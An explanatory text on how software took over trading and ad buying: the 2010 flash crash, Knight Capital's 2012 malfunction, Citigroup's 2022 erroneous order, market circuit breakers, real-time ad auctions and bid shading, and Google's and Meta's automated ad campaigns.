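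Market makers had to quote prices at all times, and some did so with "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real bids had gone, orders to sell at any price were filled at these quotes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities occurred at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. Investors who had sold at 50 percent below the 2:40 price got nothing back, because their trades fell short of that threshold.

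Shutting down protected each firm, but the joint report warned that the market can run out of buyers when many firms withdraw at once.

### How the program sped itself up

The program's instructions treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. A simple model shows the problem. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, including the program's own sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are:

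S′ = 0.09 × (10,000 + k × S)

In the first minute, the program sells 900 contracts, 9 percent of the 10,000 that traded before it started. What happens next depends on how often high-frequency traders resell the contracts.

| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,957 |
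| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | Keeps growing |

The investors who want to buy are the same in every row, but the program sells twice as fast in the second row as in the first. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09), every contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one in the following minute.

The real market was more complicated, but the last seconds before the pause followed this pattern. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts in those seconds, about 49 percent of a total of about 55,000. If trading had continued at that pace for a full minute, the program would have aimed to sell nearly 20,000 contracts in the next minute. High-frequency traders had bought almost nothing on balance, so very little of this volume came from anybody who wanted to keep the contracts.

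The same fund company had made a sale of similar or greater size within the previous year. That sale combined manual trading with algorithms and took about five hours. Selling 75,000 contracts in that time is about 250 a minute, compared with an average of nearly 4,000 a minute in May 2010. People decided how much to sell both times, but in May 2010 they left more of the pace to the program. A price limit, like the one in the earlier example of a fund buying 100,000 shares, would have stopped the selling once the price fell too far.

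### The argument over the cause

The joint report named the fund's sale as the main trigger, on a day when the market was already short of buyers. CME objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9 percent of volume while it was under way. The volume figure is a weak defence because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The timing of the program's sales is a stronger objection. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. This faster selling did not cause a second crash once buyers had returned, so the sale was dangerous only when buyers were scarce.

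High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade over four days to group more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded, and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought during the fall. As prices fell, the relationship between trading and price movements did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders, but it did for slower market makers.

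This finding shows that high-frequency traders did not behave unusually, but they may still have made the fall worse. Their normal trading included buying just before prices rose and selling just before they fell. In the three days before the crash, they made 55 percent of aggressive sales (those that hit a waiting bid) in the last 100 contracts before each price drop, compared with their usual 34 percent. Just before the pause, they also sold about 2,000 contracts while prices continued to fall sharply.

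The joint report's account of the futures market relied partly on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) offers a separate check, using every order in the E-mini's order book, not only completed trades. It found the report's explanation consistent with the data. It also included a simulation in which a large sale into a nervous market could cause a crash without any news.

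Other researchers put more weight on how trading was split across venues. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the E-mini and other markets broke down, which left the fund selling to the few buyers in a single market. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, using data from the seller, found that half of its orders were of this type.

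In 2015, five years after the crash, the US government brought a criminal case against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. It accused him of spoofing in the E-mini, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the complaint by the CFTC (2015), his program typically kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book, each one price step from the next. The regulator's *Release Number 7156-15* puts the pressure from these orders at close to $200 million, over more than two hours before the crash. Terrence Hendershott, the economist who led the autoquote study, supplied an affidavit for the CFTC.

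Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. His orders were too far from the current price to execute, and they found little or no link between orders at that distance and later price changes. However, they could not rule out that other programs had reacted to his orders. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Fortune, 2016). In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his help in identifying other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). The plea establishes that Sarao spoofed the market, but the economic evidence that his spoofing caused the crash remains weak.

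### Knight Capital's eighth server

Two years later, a trading program at a single firm, Knight Capital, went wrong in an otherwise calm market. Knight, the electronic market maker that had commissioned the favourable 2010 study of automated trading, handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, the NYSE was due to start a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for it. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

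Knight's order router took customers' parent orders and sent child orders to the market. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. For the new program, Knight's programmers reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

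A technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

When the market opened at 9:30, orders that carried the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

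People had several chances to stop it. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But exceeding the limit did not block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. The technical team then tried to repair the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those too.

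Knight was already breaking an SEC rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that automatically block mistaken orders and orders that would take the firm over a set financial limit. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's compliance staff had listed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

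Knight could have taken warning from an earlier accident in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set real prices. The firm fixed that system but did not check whether others had similar weaknesses. The SEC thought that having a second technician check the eight servers could have prevented the 2012 loss. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

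### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Knight's software sent warnings that staff ignored. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London also dismissed on-screen warnings. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. The resulting order was worth $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the other $189 billion through to an execution algorithm, which began selling it in small pieces. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Trading was thin on a British public holiday, and the main Swedish share index briefly fell by almost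 8 percent. In 2024 British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

Formally, a person had approved this trade, as at level 5 on the scale of automation. But the approval screen mixed serious warnings with trivial ones and made it easy to accept them all at once. Citigroup also had no hard block (a limit that nobody at the trading desk can override) that would reject the whole order. The $444 billion order was thousands of times larger than the trader intended, so even a very generous limit would have stopped it.

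### What the controls do

After 2010, regulators and exchanges added controls inside trading firms to check the firms' orders. They also added controls in the market that respond to price movements, whoever caused them.

| Control | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | An order that is too large, too far from the market price, a duplicate, or beyond the firm's financial limit | The firm's system rejects the order |
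| Kill switch | Signs that a program is malfunctioning | Staff cancel all of the program's waiting orders at once |
| Price bands | The price of one share reaches a limit, 5 percent from its recent average for most large US companies | No trade can take place outside the band. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent from the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels, and for the rest of the day at the third |

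The price bands replaced a simpler rule from June 2010, which halted trading in a share for five minutes after its price moved 10 percent. That rule took effect only after a trade at a bad price, whereas the bands prevent such trades. The bands also apply across all US venues, which matters because pausing trading on only some venues can make things worse. On May 6, 2010, the NYSE slowed trading in some shares, and brokers sent their orders to other venues with fewer buyers. In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the CFTC and SEC staffs reported disagreement over whether the NYSE's slowdown had helped or harmed the market.

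The threshold for market-wide trading halts was also lowered. No halt took effect on May 6, even though the broad market fell 9 to 10 percent below its opening level. Since 2013 the first halt has been set at a 7 percent drop, which would probably have stopped trading that afternoon.

The European Union went further in regulating the programs themselves. Since January 2018, its rules have required firms to test trading algorithms outside the live market before using them. Firms must also be able to cancel all their waiting orders immediately, and must monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again, which would have stopped Power Peg early. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, so they applied to Citigroup in 2022.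 They did not prevent the error there, because the firm chose where to set its blocks and how to show its warnings.

### How the controls have performed

The first severe test of the price bands came on August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. The bands worked as designed, and no large company's shares traded at a cent. But SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and funds, many of them repeat halts in the same securities. Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Some that tracked the S&P 500 fell more than 20 percent for a time, while the index was down about 5 percent.

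Arbitrage firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In 2015, many shares were halted or not yet open, so nobody could be sure what the funds' holdings were worth, and the firms held back. The pauses therefore contributed to the problem. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, had warned that the reforms did not rule out another flash crash with a different cause. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause, so that it is less likely to halt again immediately.

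In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger the 7 percent halt on four days: March 9, 12, 16 and 18. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes without a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010. The halts did not stop the decline. On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had paused, and on March 16 it closed down 12 percent for the day. A five-second pause was enough in the flash crash because the price had fallen for lack of buyers even though buyers existed. In March 2020 investors were responding to a real threat to the economy, and a pause could only give them time to think.

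Controls are also software, and they can fail. On June 3, 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands led to halts in dozens of US stocks. Berkshire Hathaway shares appeared to drop by more than 99 percent, and the NYSE cancelled the trades.

The tariff announcements of April 2025 showed a gap in the market-wide halts. The S&P 500 lost 4.8 percent on April 3 and 6.0 percent on April 4, more than 10 percent in two days, but trading continued because the index never fell 7 percent within one day, the drop that triggers a halt. On the morning of April 7, a false report that the US government would pause the tariffs sent the index from a loss of more than 4 percent to a gain of more than 3 percent, and most of the gain vanished within minutes of the denial. The halts apply only to falls, so a rise of any size would not have triggered one.

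Crypto markets have much weaker controls. They trade around the clock, and their exchanges have no shared mechanism for halting trading. Many customers buy with borrowed money, and when prices fall, the exchange's software automatically sells their holdings to recover the loan. On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and bitcoin fell by more than 10 percent. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of forced closures within a day, the largest total on record at the time, and some smaller coins briefly lost most of their value. Like the portfolio insurers of 1987, these programs sold because prices had fallen, but in 1987 traders on the telephone held back some of the orders.

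## How did software take over the buying of individual ad impressions?

The online magazine HotWired ran the web's first true banner advertisement, for the telephone company AT&T, on October 27, 1994, according to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016). At first, advertisers bought such space by hand. A media buyer called a publisher (the owner of a website), negotiated a price per thousand impressions and signed an insertion order, a contract to show the ad a set number of times in a set place.

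Suppose a tent maker ordered 2 million impressions on a news site at $10 per thousand, or $20,000. The publisher had to deliver all 2 million or pay a penalty. But the order did not specify who would see them, so the tent maker paid the same one cent to reach a keen hiker as to reach somebody who hated camping. A buyer who waited until the end of a month's run to check the results had already spent the money.

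In the *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), published by the US trade body IAB with the accounting firm PwC, CNN sales executive Guy Griggs remembers selling basic banners with "no advanced targeting, measurement, or custom units". The sums were small enough to handle this way. Another executive, Amanda Richman, recalls that when her agency won Coca-Cola's digital business in the late 1990s, the annual budget was $1 million.

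### Networks and exchanges

Publishers could not sell all their ad space by contract, so from 1996 ad networks collected the leftover impressions of many sites and sold them to many advertisers. *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (Yuan, Wang and Zhao, 2013) estimates that before 2009 contracts covered a little over 40 percent of impressions and networks handled the rest.

An advertiser gave the network its rules and bids in advance, and the network's software applied them to each impression. The software matched ads to the words on the page or to the sites a person had visited. Many advertisers paid only when somebody clicked or bought, so the network bore the risk of showing the ad to the wrong people. Google sold the ads beside its search results in a similar way from 2002. Advertisers bid on search terms, and software held an auction for each search.

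As networks multiplied, some had far more impressions than they could sell. Advertisers joined several networks to find enough cheap space, then struggled to divide their budgets among them. Ad exchanges connected the networks, so that one network's unsold space could reach another's advertisers. In 2004 Right Media, a New York company, introduced prices that varied by impression, and it opened its exchange on April 1, 2005, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. *Internet Advertising* (2012) lists four other exchanges from about the same time. In 2007 Yahoo acquired Right Media and Microsoft acquired a rival, AdECN. A year later Google paid $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, whose software placed and tracked ads across many sites.

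Real-time bidding followed in 2009, when the major exchanges began to ask outside programs for a bid on every impression. An advertiser's rules had been stored on the network's computers until then, but now the advertiser's own program received a description of the page and the person. It could also use what the advertiser already knew, such as that this person had looked at a tent the day before. Most advertisers hired a demand-side platform, a company whose software bids for many advertisers, and publishers hired supply-side platforms to sell for them. In 2010 the industry published OpenRTB, a common format for requests and bids, so that one program could bid on many exchanges.

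### One auction, step by step

Suppose somebody opens an article about hiking, and the page has one empty slot.

1. Code in the page asks the publisher's supply-side platform for an ad.
2. The platform sends out a bid request, either directly or through an exchange. It describes the slot, the site and whatever the publisher shares about the reader, and gives the lowest price the publisher will accept.
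3. Each demand-side platform that receives the request looks for campaigns that fit the reader and still have money to spend. Its software predicts how likely the reader is to respond to each ad, then returns an ad and a bid, or declines.
4. The exchange picks the highest bid.
5. The winning ad appears with the rest of the page.

Google puts the time from request to bid at around 100 milliseconds. Its guide for firms that build bidding programs, *Testing and Releasing Your Application*, lists deadlines from 80 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the ad format and the type of auction. A page with three ad slots normally sets off three auctions.

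Speed matters less in ad auctions than in share trading. An ad exchange collects bids until a deadline and then compares them, which is close to what Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed for share markets. A bidder gains nothing by answering in 20 milliseconds instead of 80, so it can use the extra time to make a better prediction.

### What one impression is worth

The most an advertiser should pay for an impression is the average profit it expects from it:

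Bid = probability of a sale × value of a sale

Suppose the tent maker earns $40 on each tent before advertising costs. Its demand-side platform predicts a 0.5 percent chance that the hiking reader clicks on the ad and a 10 percent chance that someone who clicks will buy. The probability of a sale is 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, so the impression is worth 0.0005 × $40 = $0.02, or $20 per thousand. At that price the tent maker breaks even, because 2,000 impressions cost $40 and bring one sale on average. Impressions for a reader who is a tenth as likely to buy are worth $2 per thousand.

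People set the value of a sale, the budget and the kinds of reader to target. The software estimates the probability of a sale, sets the price and places the bid without a person approving the purchase.

The probability is hard to estimate because sales are rare. At a rate of 0.0005 sales per impression, a campaign of 10,000 impressions produces about five sales, too few to show which readers respond best. A platform can learn more by pooling results from many campaigns. Even clicks are scarce. The advertisers' records that Yuan and colleagues sampled from a British exchange in 2013 contained about 53 million impressions and 73,000 clicks, or 1.4 clicks per thousand impressions.

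Much of the early bidding was crude. One advertiser in those records bid the same price for every impression and spent its daily budget as fast as it could, so it ran out early. Bidders also crowded into the early morning, when few people were online, and drove up prices, although people were most likely to buy in the evening. Programs placed these bids using simple settings that people had chosen.

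### Why bidders stopped offering full value

For years most exchanges used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the tent maker bids its full $20 per thousand and the next bid is $12, it pays $12. It has no reason to bid less, because a lower bid would not reduce the price and could make it lose the impression.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A tent maker that still bids $20 gains nothing when it wins, so it should bid less, a practice the industry calls bid shading. How much less depends on what rivals bid. The table assumes that the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $20 per thousand impressions.

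| Tent maker's bid | Chance of winning | Gain per thousand won | Average gain per thousand on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25% | $15 | $3.75 |
| $10 | 50% | $10 | $5.00 |
| $15 | 75% | $5 | $3.75 |
| $20 | 100% | $0 | $0.00 |

The best bid is $10, half of what the impressions are worth. If every bidder shades correctly, the publisher may earn no more than before. Suppose two bidders each value the impressions at a random amount between $0 and $20. In a second-price auction, the publisher receives the lower value, which averages $6.67. In a first-price auction, each bidder offers half of its value, so the publisher receives half of the higher value. The higher value averages $13.33, so the publisher again earns $6.67 on average. Economists call this revenue equivalence. It depends on assumptions that real ad markets do not meet, such as that bidders resemble one another.

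Publishers nevertheless wanted the change, because they saw winners paying far less than they had bid. The gap between the two highest bids was sometimes as much as 70 percent. Some exchanges had already recovered part of the difference with a "soft floor", a price below which a winning bidder paid its own bid, and they did not always tell advertisers. Yuan and colleagues found that winners paid exactly what they bid for about 40 percent of the impressions in their sample, which made up 55.4 percent of the cost. Some advertisers also suspected that exchanges set minimum prices after seeing the bids. An open first-price auction removed that suspicion. Several exchanges began testing it in September 2017, and Google finished switching in September 2019.

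Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, studied Xandr, a large exchange where groups of publishers switched to first-price auctions on four different dates. They compared publishers that had switched with others that had not. The average price of an impression jumped by 25 to 70 percent, which suggests that many bidders kept offering close to full value. After the three later switches, the increase tended to fade within one or two months as bidders learned to bid below full value. The fading is less certain than the jump because its size depends on the statistical method. With one method, there was no clear jump after the last switch.

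Some bidding programs also adapted better than others. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers that used the exchange's own bidding algorithm than for those that used others. Goke and colleagues also cite Alcobendas and Zeithammer's study of a single publisher, in which bids for about half of the ads were still too high three months after the switch. Under the new rules, software had to predict rivals' bids as well as the reader's response.

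### Why people could not keep pricing by hand

A large publisher can receive tens of thousands of ad requests a second. Even if a company could hire enough people to answer them, it would lose money, because an employee who costs $30 an hour and needs ten seconds to judge each impression would add about eight cents to the price of an impression worth two cents.

Advertisers could avoid that cost by paying one price for a whole block, as they did with insertion orders. But this became a bad deal once rivals had data on individual readers. Suppose one reader in ten is a hiker, worth $20 per thousand impressions to any tent maker, and the others are worth $2. A tent maker without data bids the average, $3.80, for everyone. A rival with data bids slightly more than $3.80 for the hikers and no more than $2 for the rest. The first tent maker wins only the readers worth $2 and, in a first-price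 auction, pays $3.80 for them. A market maker with an out-of-date price has the same problem.

Publishers also turned to exchanges because they brought in more bidders, at little extra cost, for impressions that salespeople had failed to sell.

### How far it spread

Programmatic buying already accounted for 51.7 percent of worldwide spending on display advertising (banners, video and similar formats) in 2014, the first year in the research firm EMARKETER's series. Mitchell-Wolf (2025), in *Programmatic is driving growth in worldwide display ad spending*, forecast 90.0 percent for 2026. The US share was already about 92 percent in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *FAQ on programmatic advertising*. EMARKETER expected US programmatic spending to pass $220 billion in 2026.

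The 2014 share looks high for a method only five years old, probably in large part because EMARKETER (2026) counts every display ad that software sells or delivers. That includes ads on social networks such as Facebook, which sell their own space through their own systems. The research firm IDC, which counted differently, forecast that programmatic would not reach 60 percent of display transactions until 2019, according to Adobe's *15 Years of Defining Programmatic*.

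The programmatic share also depends on which ads the total includes. IAB counted $162.4 billion of US programmatic revenue in 2025, up 20.5 percent in a year. That is 55 percent of all US internet advertising, including search ads. Software also sets many of the bids in the large search ad market, but the usual programmatic counts leave search ads out.

### Deals that people still make

Much programmatic spending happens outside auctions open to everybody. *Digital Simplified Programmatic* (2013), from the trade body IAB, separated four kinds of sale to clear up confusion between "programmatic" and "real-time bidding". The table uses their current names.

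| Kind of sale | Who can buy | Price | What the buyer's software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic guaranteed | One chosen buyer | Fixed, for an agreed number of impressions | Little or nothing |
| Preferred deal | One chosen buyer | Fixed, with no agreed number | Whether to take each impression |
| Private marketplace | Invited buyers | Auction, usually above a negotiated minimum | The bid for each impression |
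| Open auction | Any connected buyer | Auction | The bid, and often which site to buy from |

The first two kinds together make up programmatic direct. Bourne, in *US Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Ad Tech Trends H2 2026*, expects it to take 76.3 percent of US programmatic spending in 2026, but only 50.4 percent when social networks are excluded. The share drops because most social advertising counts as direct. The larger figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of the buying people decide, since an advertiser on a social network chooses the network but the network's software chooses the individual impressions. The 50.4 percent is closer to the share of spending for which a buyer and a seller have agreed on a price.

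Private marketplaces account for part of the remaining half. The advertising software company Basis Technologies estimates that private marketplaces and direct deals together account for more than 91 percent of US programmatic display spending, which leaves less than 9 percent for open auctions. So software took over nearly all ad delivery, while people kept much of the choice of whom to deal with.

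Buyers moved toward private deals because they wanted more control. In AdExchanger's *EMarketer*, a trade article written before 2020, EMARKETER analyst Lauren Fisher said advertisers worried about their ads appearing beside offensive material and did not want to expose their customer data in an open market. Many still used open auctions to test unfamiliar sites, then sought private deals with the owners of those that did well.

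## How did advertisers come to hand whole campaigns to the platforms?

Real-time bidding automated the pricing of each impression, but people still chose the audience and the ads. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have since taken over many of these choices for ads on their own services. Advertisers there increasingly run goal-based campaigns, in which they set a goal and a budget and the platform decides most of the rest. The shift began with search ads in 2007, when Google offered to set advertisers' bids for them.

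### From a price per click to a price per sale

Advertisers on Google's search pages normally pay when somebody clicks their ad. In the early 2000s they set the highest price they would pay per click for each search term, so a bicycle shop might have bid $1.00 on "road bike" and 20 cents on "bike repair". A large advertiser had thousands of these bids, and somebody had to revise them as results came in.

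Conversion Optimizer, which Google launched in September 2007, replaced these bids with a single number, the most the advertiser wanted to pay for a conversion (a sale, or another result such as a newsletter sign-up). The software then chose a new bid for each auction. Google (2007) limited the tool to campaigns with at least 300 conversions in the previous 30 days, about ten a day, because the software based its predictions on each campaign's own history.

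Advertisers who let Conversion Optimizer set their bids still paid for every click, and Google warned that a sale could cost more than their maximum if fewer people bought than the software predicted. Google was also testing a scheme in which advertisers paid only when somebody bought or signed up, so a wrong prediction cost them nothing. Conversion Optimizer replaced that scheme in early 2008, according to Search Engine Watch's *Boost PPC Performance With Google Conversion Optimizer*.

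That article also called the tool "surprisingly under-utilized". Trying it was fairly safe, since Google (2008) promised to restore a campaign's old bids if the advertiser opted out.

### What the software does with a target

Google does not publish its bidding formula. A simple version is like the one for a single impression, but it uses the advertiser's target cost in place of the value of a sale and adds a multiplier:

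Bid per click = chance of a sale × target cost per sale × multiplier

Suppose the bicycle shop is willing to spend $50 on advertising for each bicycle it sells. The software predicts a 2 percent chance that a person who clicks will buy one, and the multiplier starts at 1, so the bid is 0.02 × $50 × 1 = $1.00. Somebody searching for a specific model might have a 4 percent chance of buying, which would make the bid $2.00.

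The multiplier corrects the bids when actual costs drift from the target. The table covers clicks with a predicted 2 percent chance of a sale. It assumes the shop pays 80 percent of its bid on average, because Google's search auctions, like second-price auctions, usually charge the winner less than its bid.

| Week | Multiplier | Bid | Average price per click | Clicks that led to a sale | Cost per sale |
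|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $0.80 | 2.0% | $40.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | $1.25 | $1.00 | 2.0% | $50.00 |
| 3 | 1.25 | $1.25 | $1.00 | 1.6% | $62.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $0.80 | 1.6% | $50.00 |

In the first week, each sale costs less in advertising than the target, so the software raises the multiplier by a quarter (50 ÷ 40) to win more clicks. In the third week, a rival cuts its prices and fewer people buy, so the software lowers the multiplier by a fifth. A real system would adjust more than once a week and would also update its predictions.

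Conversion Optimizer at first treated the advertiser's cost per acquisition (CPA) as a maximum. Google's *Target CPA Bidding* (2010) let advertisers set the average they wanted to pay instead, so the software could go above that figure on individual sales. In week 2 the shop bids $1.25 for a 2 percent chance of a sale, so it pays up to $62.50 for some sales, and cheaper ones bring the average down to $50. If the shop earns $55 on each bicycle before advertising, the campaign meets its target exactly while the shop loses money on the most expensive sales and Google earns money on them.

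In 2016 Google grouped its automatic bidding under the name Smart Bidding, which adjusts each bid to details such as the person's device, location and time of day. Shops whose products differ widely in price can instead set a target for sales revenue per dollar of advertising. If the target is $4.00 and a click brings in $4.00 of sales on average, the bid is again $1.00.

Advertisers who used Smart Bidding still chose their search terms and decided where their ads appeared. With Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in November 2021, the software makes those choices too. The advertiser provides a goal, a budget, and some text, images and video, which the software combines into ads. It then spreads the budget across search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other websites. An advertiser can describe its likely customers, but the software uses the description only as a hint. Many advertisers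 complained that they could not see where their money went, and in 2025 Google provided more detailed reports and let all advertisers block unwanted search terms.

### Three settings at Meta

Meta introduced a similar product for online shops, Advantage+ shopping campaigns, in August 2022. Advertisers could choose it or run a manual campaign instead.

In May 2025 Meta merged its manual and automated campaign types into a single process. A campaign now counts as Advantage+ if the advertiser leaves three settings to Meta's software, according to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*.

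| Setting | What Advantage+ requires | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | One budget for the whole campaign | How to divide the money among groups of ads |
| Audience | Automated or very loose targeting in at least one group of ads | Who sees those ads |
| Placement | No chosen or excluded placements in any group of ads | Whether an ad appears in, say, the Facebook feed or Instagram Stories |

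If any of the three settings is manual, Meta marks the campaign's Advantage+ status as "disabled". For example, a campaign loses the status if the advertiser excludes a single placement from it, but not if the advertiser excludes that placement for its whole account. Advertisers can still run a disabled campaign, but the label discourages manual settings. *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App* (Mahon, 2025), a post on Meta's developer blog, described a campaign with all three settings on as having reached an "optimal level of automation".

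With the automated audience, Meta treats most of what the advertiser enters as a suggestion. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, only location and minimum age are firm limits in practice. If a tent maker asks for hikers aged 25 to 40, Meta may still show its ads to retired people who have never searched for a tent. If those people buy tents, the software has found customers that the tent maker would have missed.

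Meta also changed what happens when an advertiser leaves the audience setting blank. Many advertisers create campaigns with outside software that sends instructions to Meta. Since May 2025, if this software leaves the setting blank, Meta turns on the automated audience for new groups of ads with default or loose targeting, as Mahon (2025) explained in *Marketing API*. Advertisers that want strict targeting can no longer leave the setting blank and must specify whether they want automation. In July 2026 Meta extended the rule to ads for housing, jobs and financial products, according to Farah and Jain (2026) in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*. Meta had earlier restricted targeting for such ads to prevent discrimination.

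Advertisers can let Meta choose their audience by leaving a default setting unchanged, whereas funds had to decide to use an execution algorithm.

Meta then withdrew the automated campaign types that the single process had replaced. Patel (2026) announced in *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0* that after May 19, 2026, outside software would no longer be able to create or edit them through any version of Meta's Marketing API, and that Meta would later pause any that remained. The old shopping campaigns had let advertisers cap the share of the budget that went to existing customers, who might well have bought again without seeing an ad. The new campaigns have no such cap, though an advertiser can recreate it manually with two separate groups of ads.

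Other controls became weaker. In January 2025 Meta stopped advertisers from excluding people by detailed characteristics such as their interests. Since October 2025 advertisers have been able to let Meta spend up to 5 percent of their budget on placements they have excluded, if its software predicts good results. MediaPost's *Meta API Update Finds Alt Uses For Excluded Ad Placements* reports that advertisers using outside software have to opt in.

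### Why advertisers accepted it

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, so Meta could no longer see many of the purchases that followed its ads. A single advertiser already had few sales to learn from and could now trace only some of them, while Meta could estimate the missing ones from the data of millions of advertisers. In 2022 Nicola Mendelsohn, a Meta executive, told AdExchanger that "it did get harder to measure performance on our platforms" and described this as the backdrop to Meta's new automated tools.

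Google's tool was already 14 years old by then, and some features that Meta put under the Advantage+ name existed before 2021, so Apple's change probably sped up a shift that had already begun.

Automation also suits small advertisers that have no marketing staff. An employee who earns $30 an hour and spends five hours a week adjusting ads costs about $650 a month. That is trivial for a chain that spends $1 million a month on ads, but it raises the cost of advertising by 65 percent for a shop that spends $1,000. Meta's 2022 launch included a tool that built an audience from the details on a business's Facebook page. In a testimonial that Meta published, a manager at KIDLY, a British children's retailer, reported better returns "with little time and effort required".

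Meta also needed the change. Its advertising revenue fell by nearly 4 percent in the third quarter of 2022, according to *Meta's latest tool helps marketers streamline, combine, and optimize campaigns* (Feger, 2022). In the third quarter of 2026, advertising revenue rose by 26 percent to $63.06 billion, out of total revenue of $64.60 billion. The number of impressions grew by 10 percent and the average price of an ad by 14 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

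Higher prices do not necessarily mean advertisers get a worse deal, because an ad that is more likely to lead to a sale is worth more. But Meta both sells the ad space and decides how much of it each advertiser buys, a conflict of interest that a demand-side platform, which buys from many sellers, largely avoids. In the bicycle example, the seller gains if the software keeps paying $62.50 per sale, whether or not the shop gains too.

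### Evidence from the sellers

Much of the evidence that automated campaigns work comes from the companies that sell them. The best-known figure is from Meta's *Introducing New Automation Tools to Increase Sales and Drive Growth* (2022), which reported that Advantage+ shopping campaigns had a 12 percent lower cost per purchase than advertisers' usual ads. The figure came from 15 A/B tests, which show different versions of a campaign to separate groups of people.

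Because it comes from A/B tests, the result is reasonable evidence that the product beat the participating advertisers' ordinary campaigns. But Meta did not explain how it chose the 15 tests or how much the results varied. The ordinary campaigns may also have been poorly run, in which case a skilled advertiser could gain less. The tests counted purchases, which does not establish that the ads caused them. Meta also used its own figure, a 22 percent improvement in performance, to justify removing the targeting exclusions, and Google relied on its own analysis to promote Conversion Optimizer in 2010.

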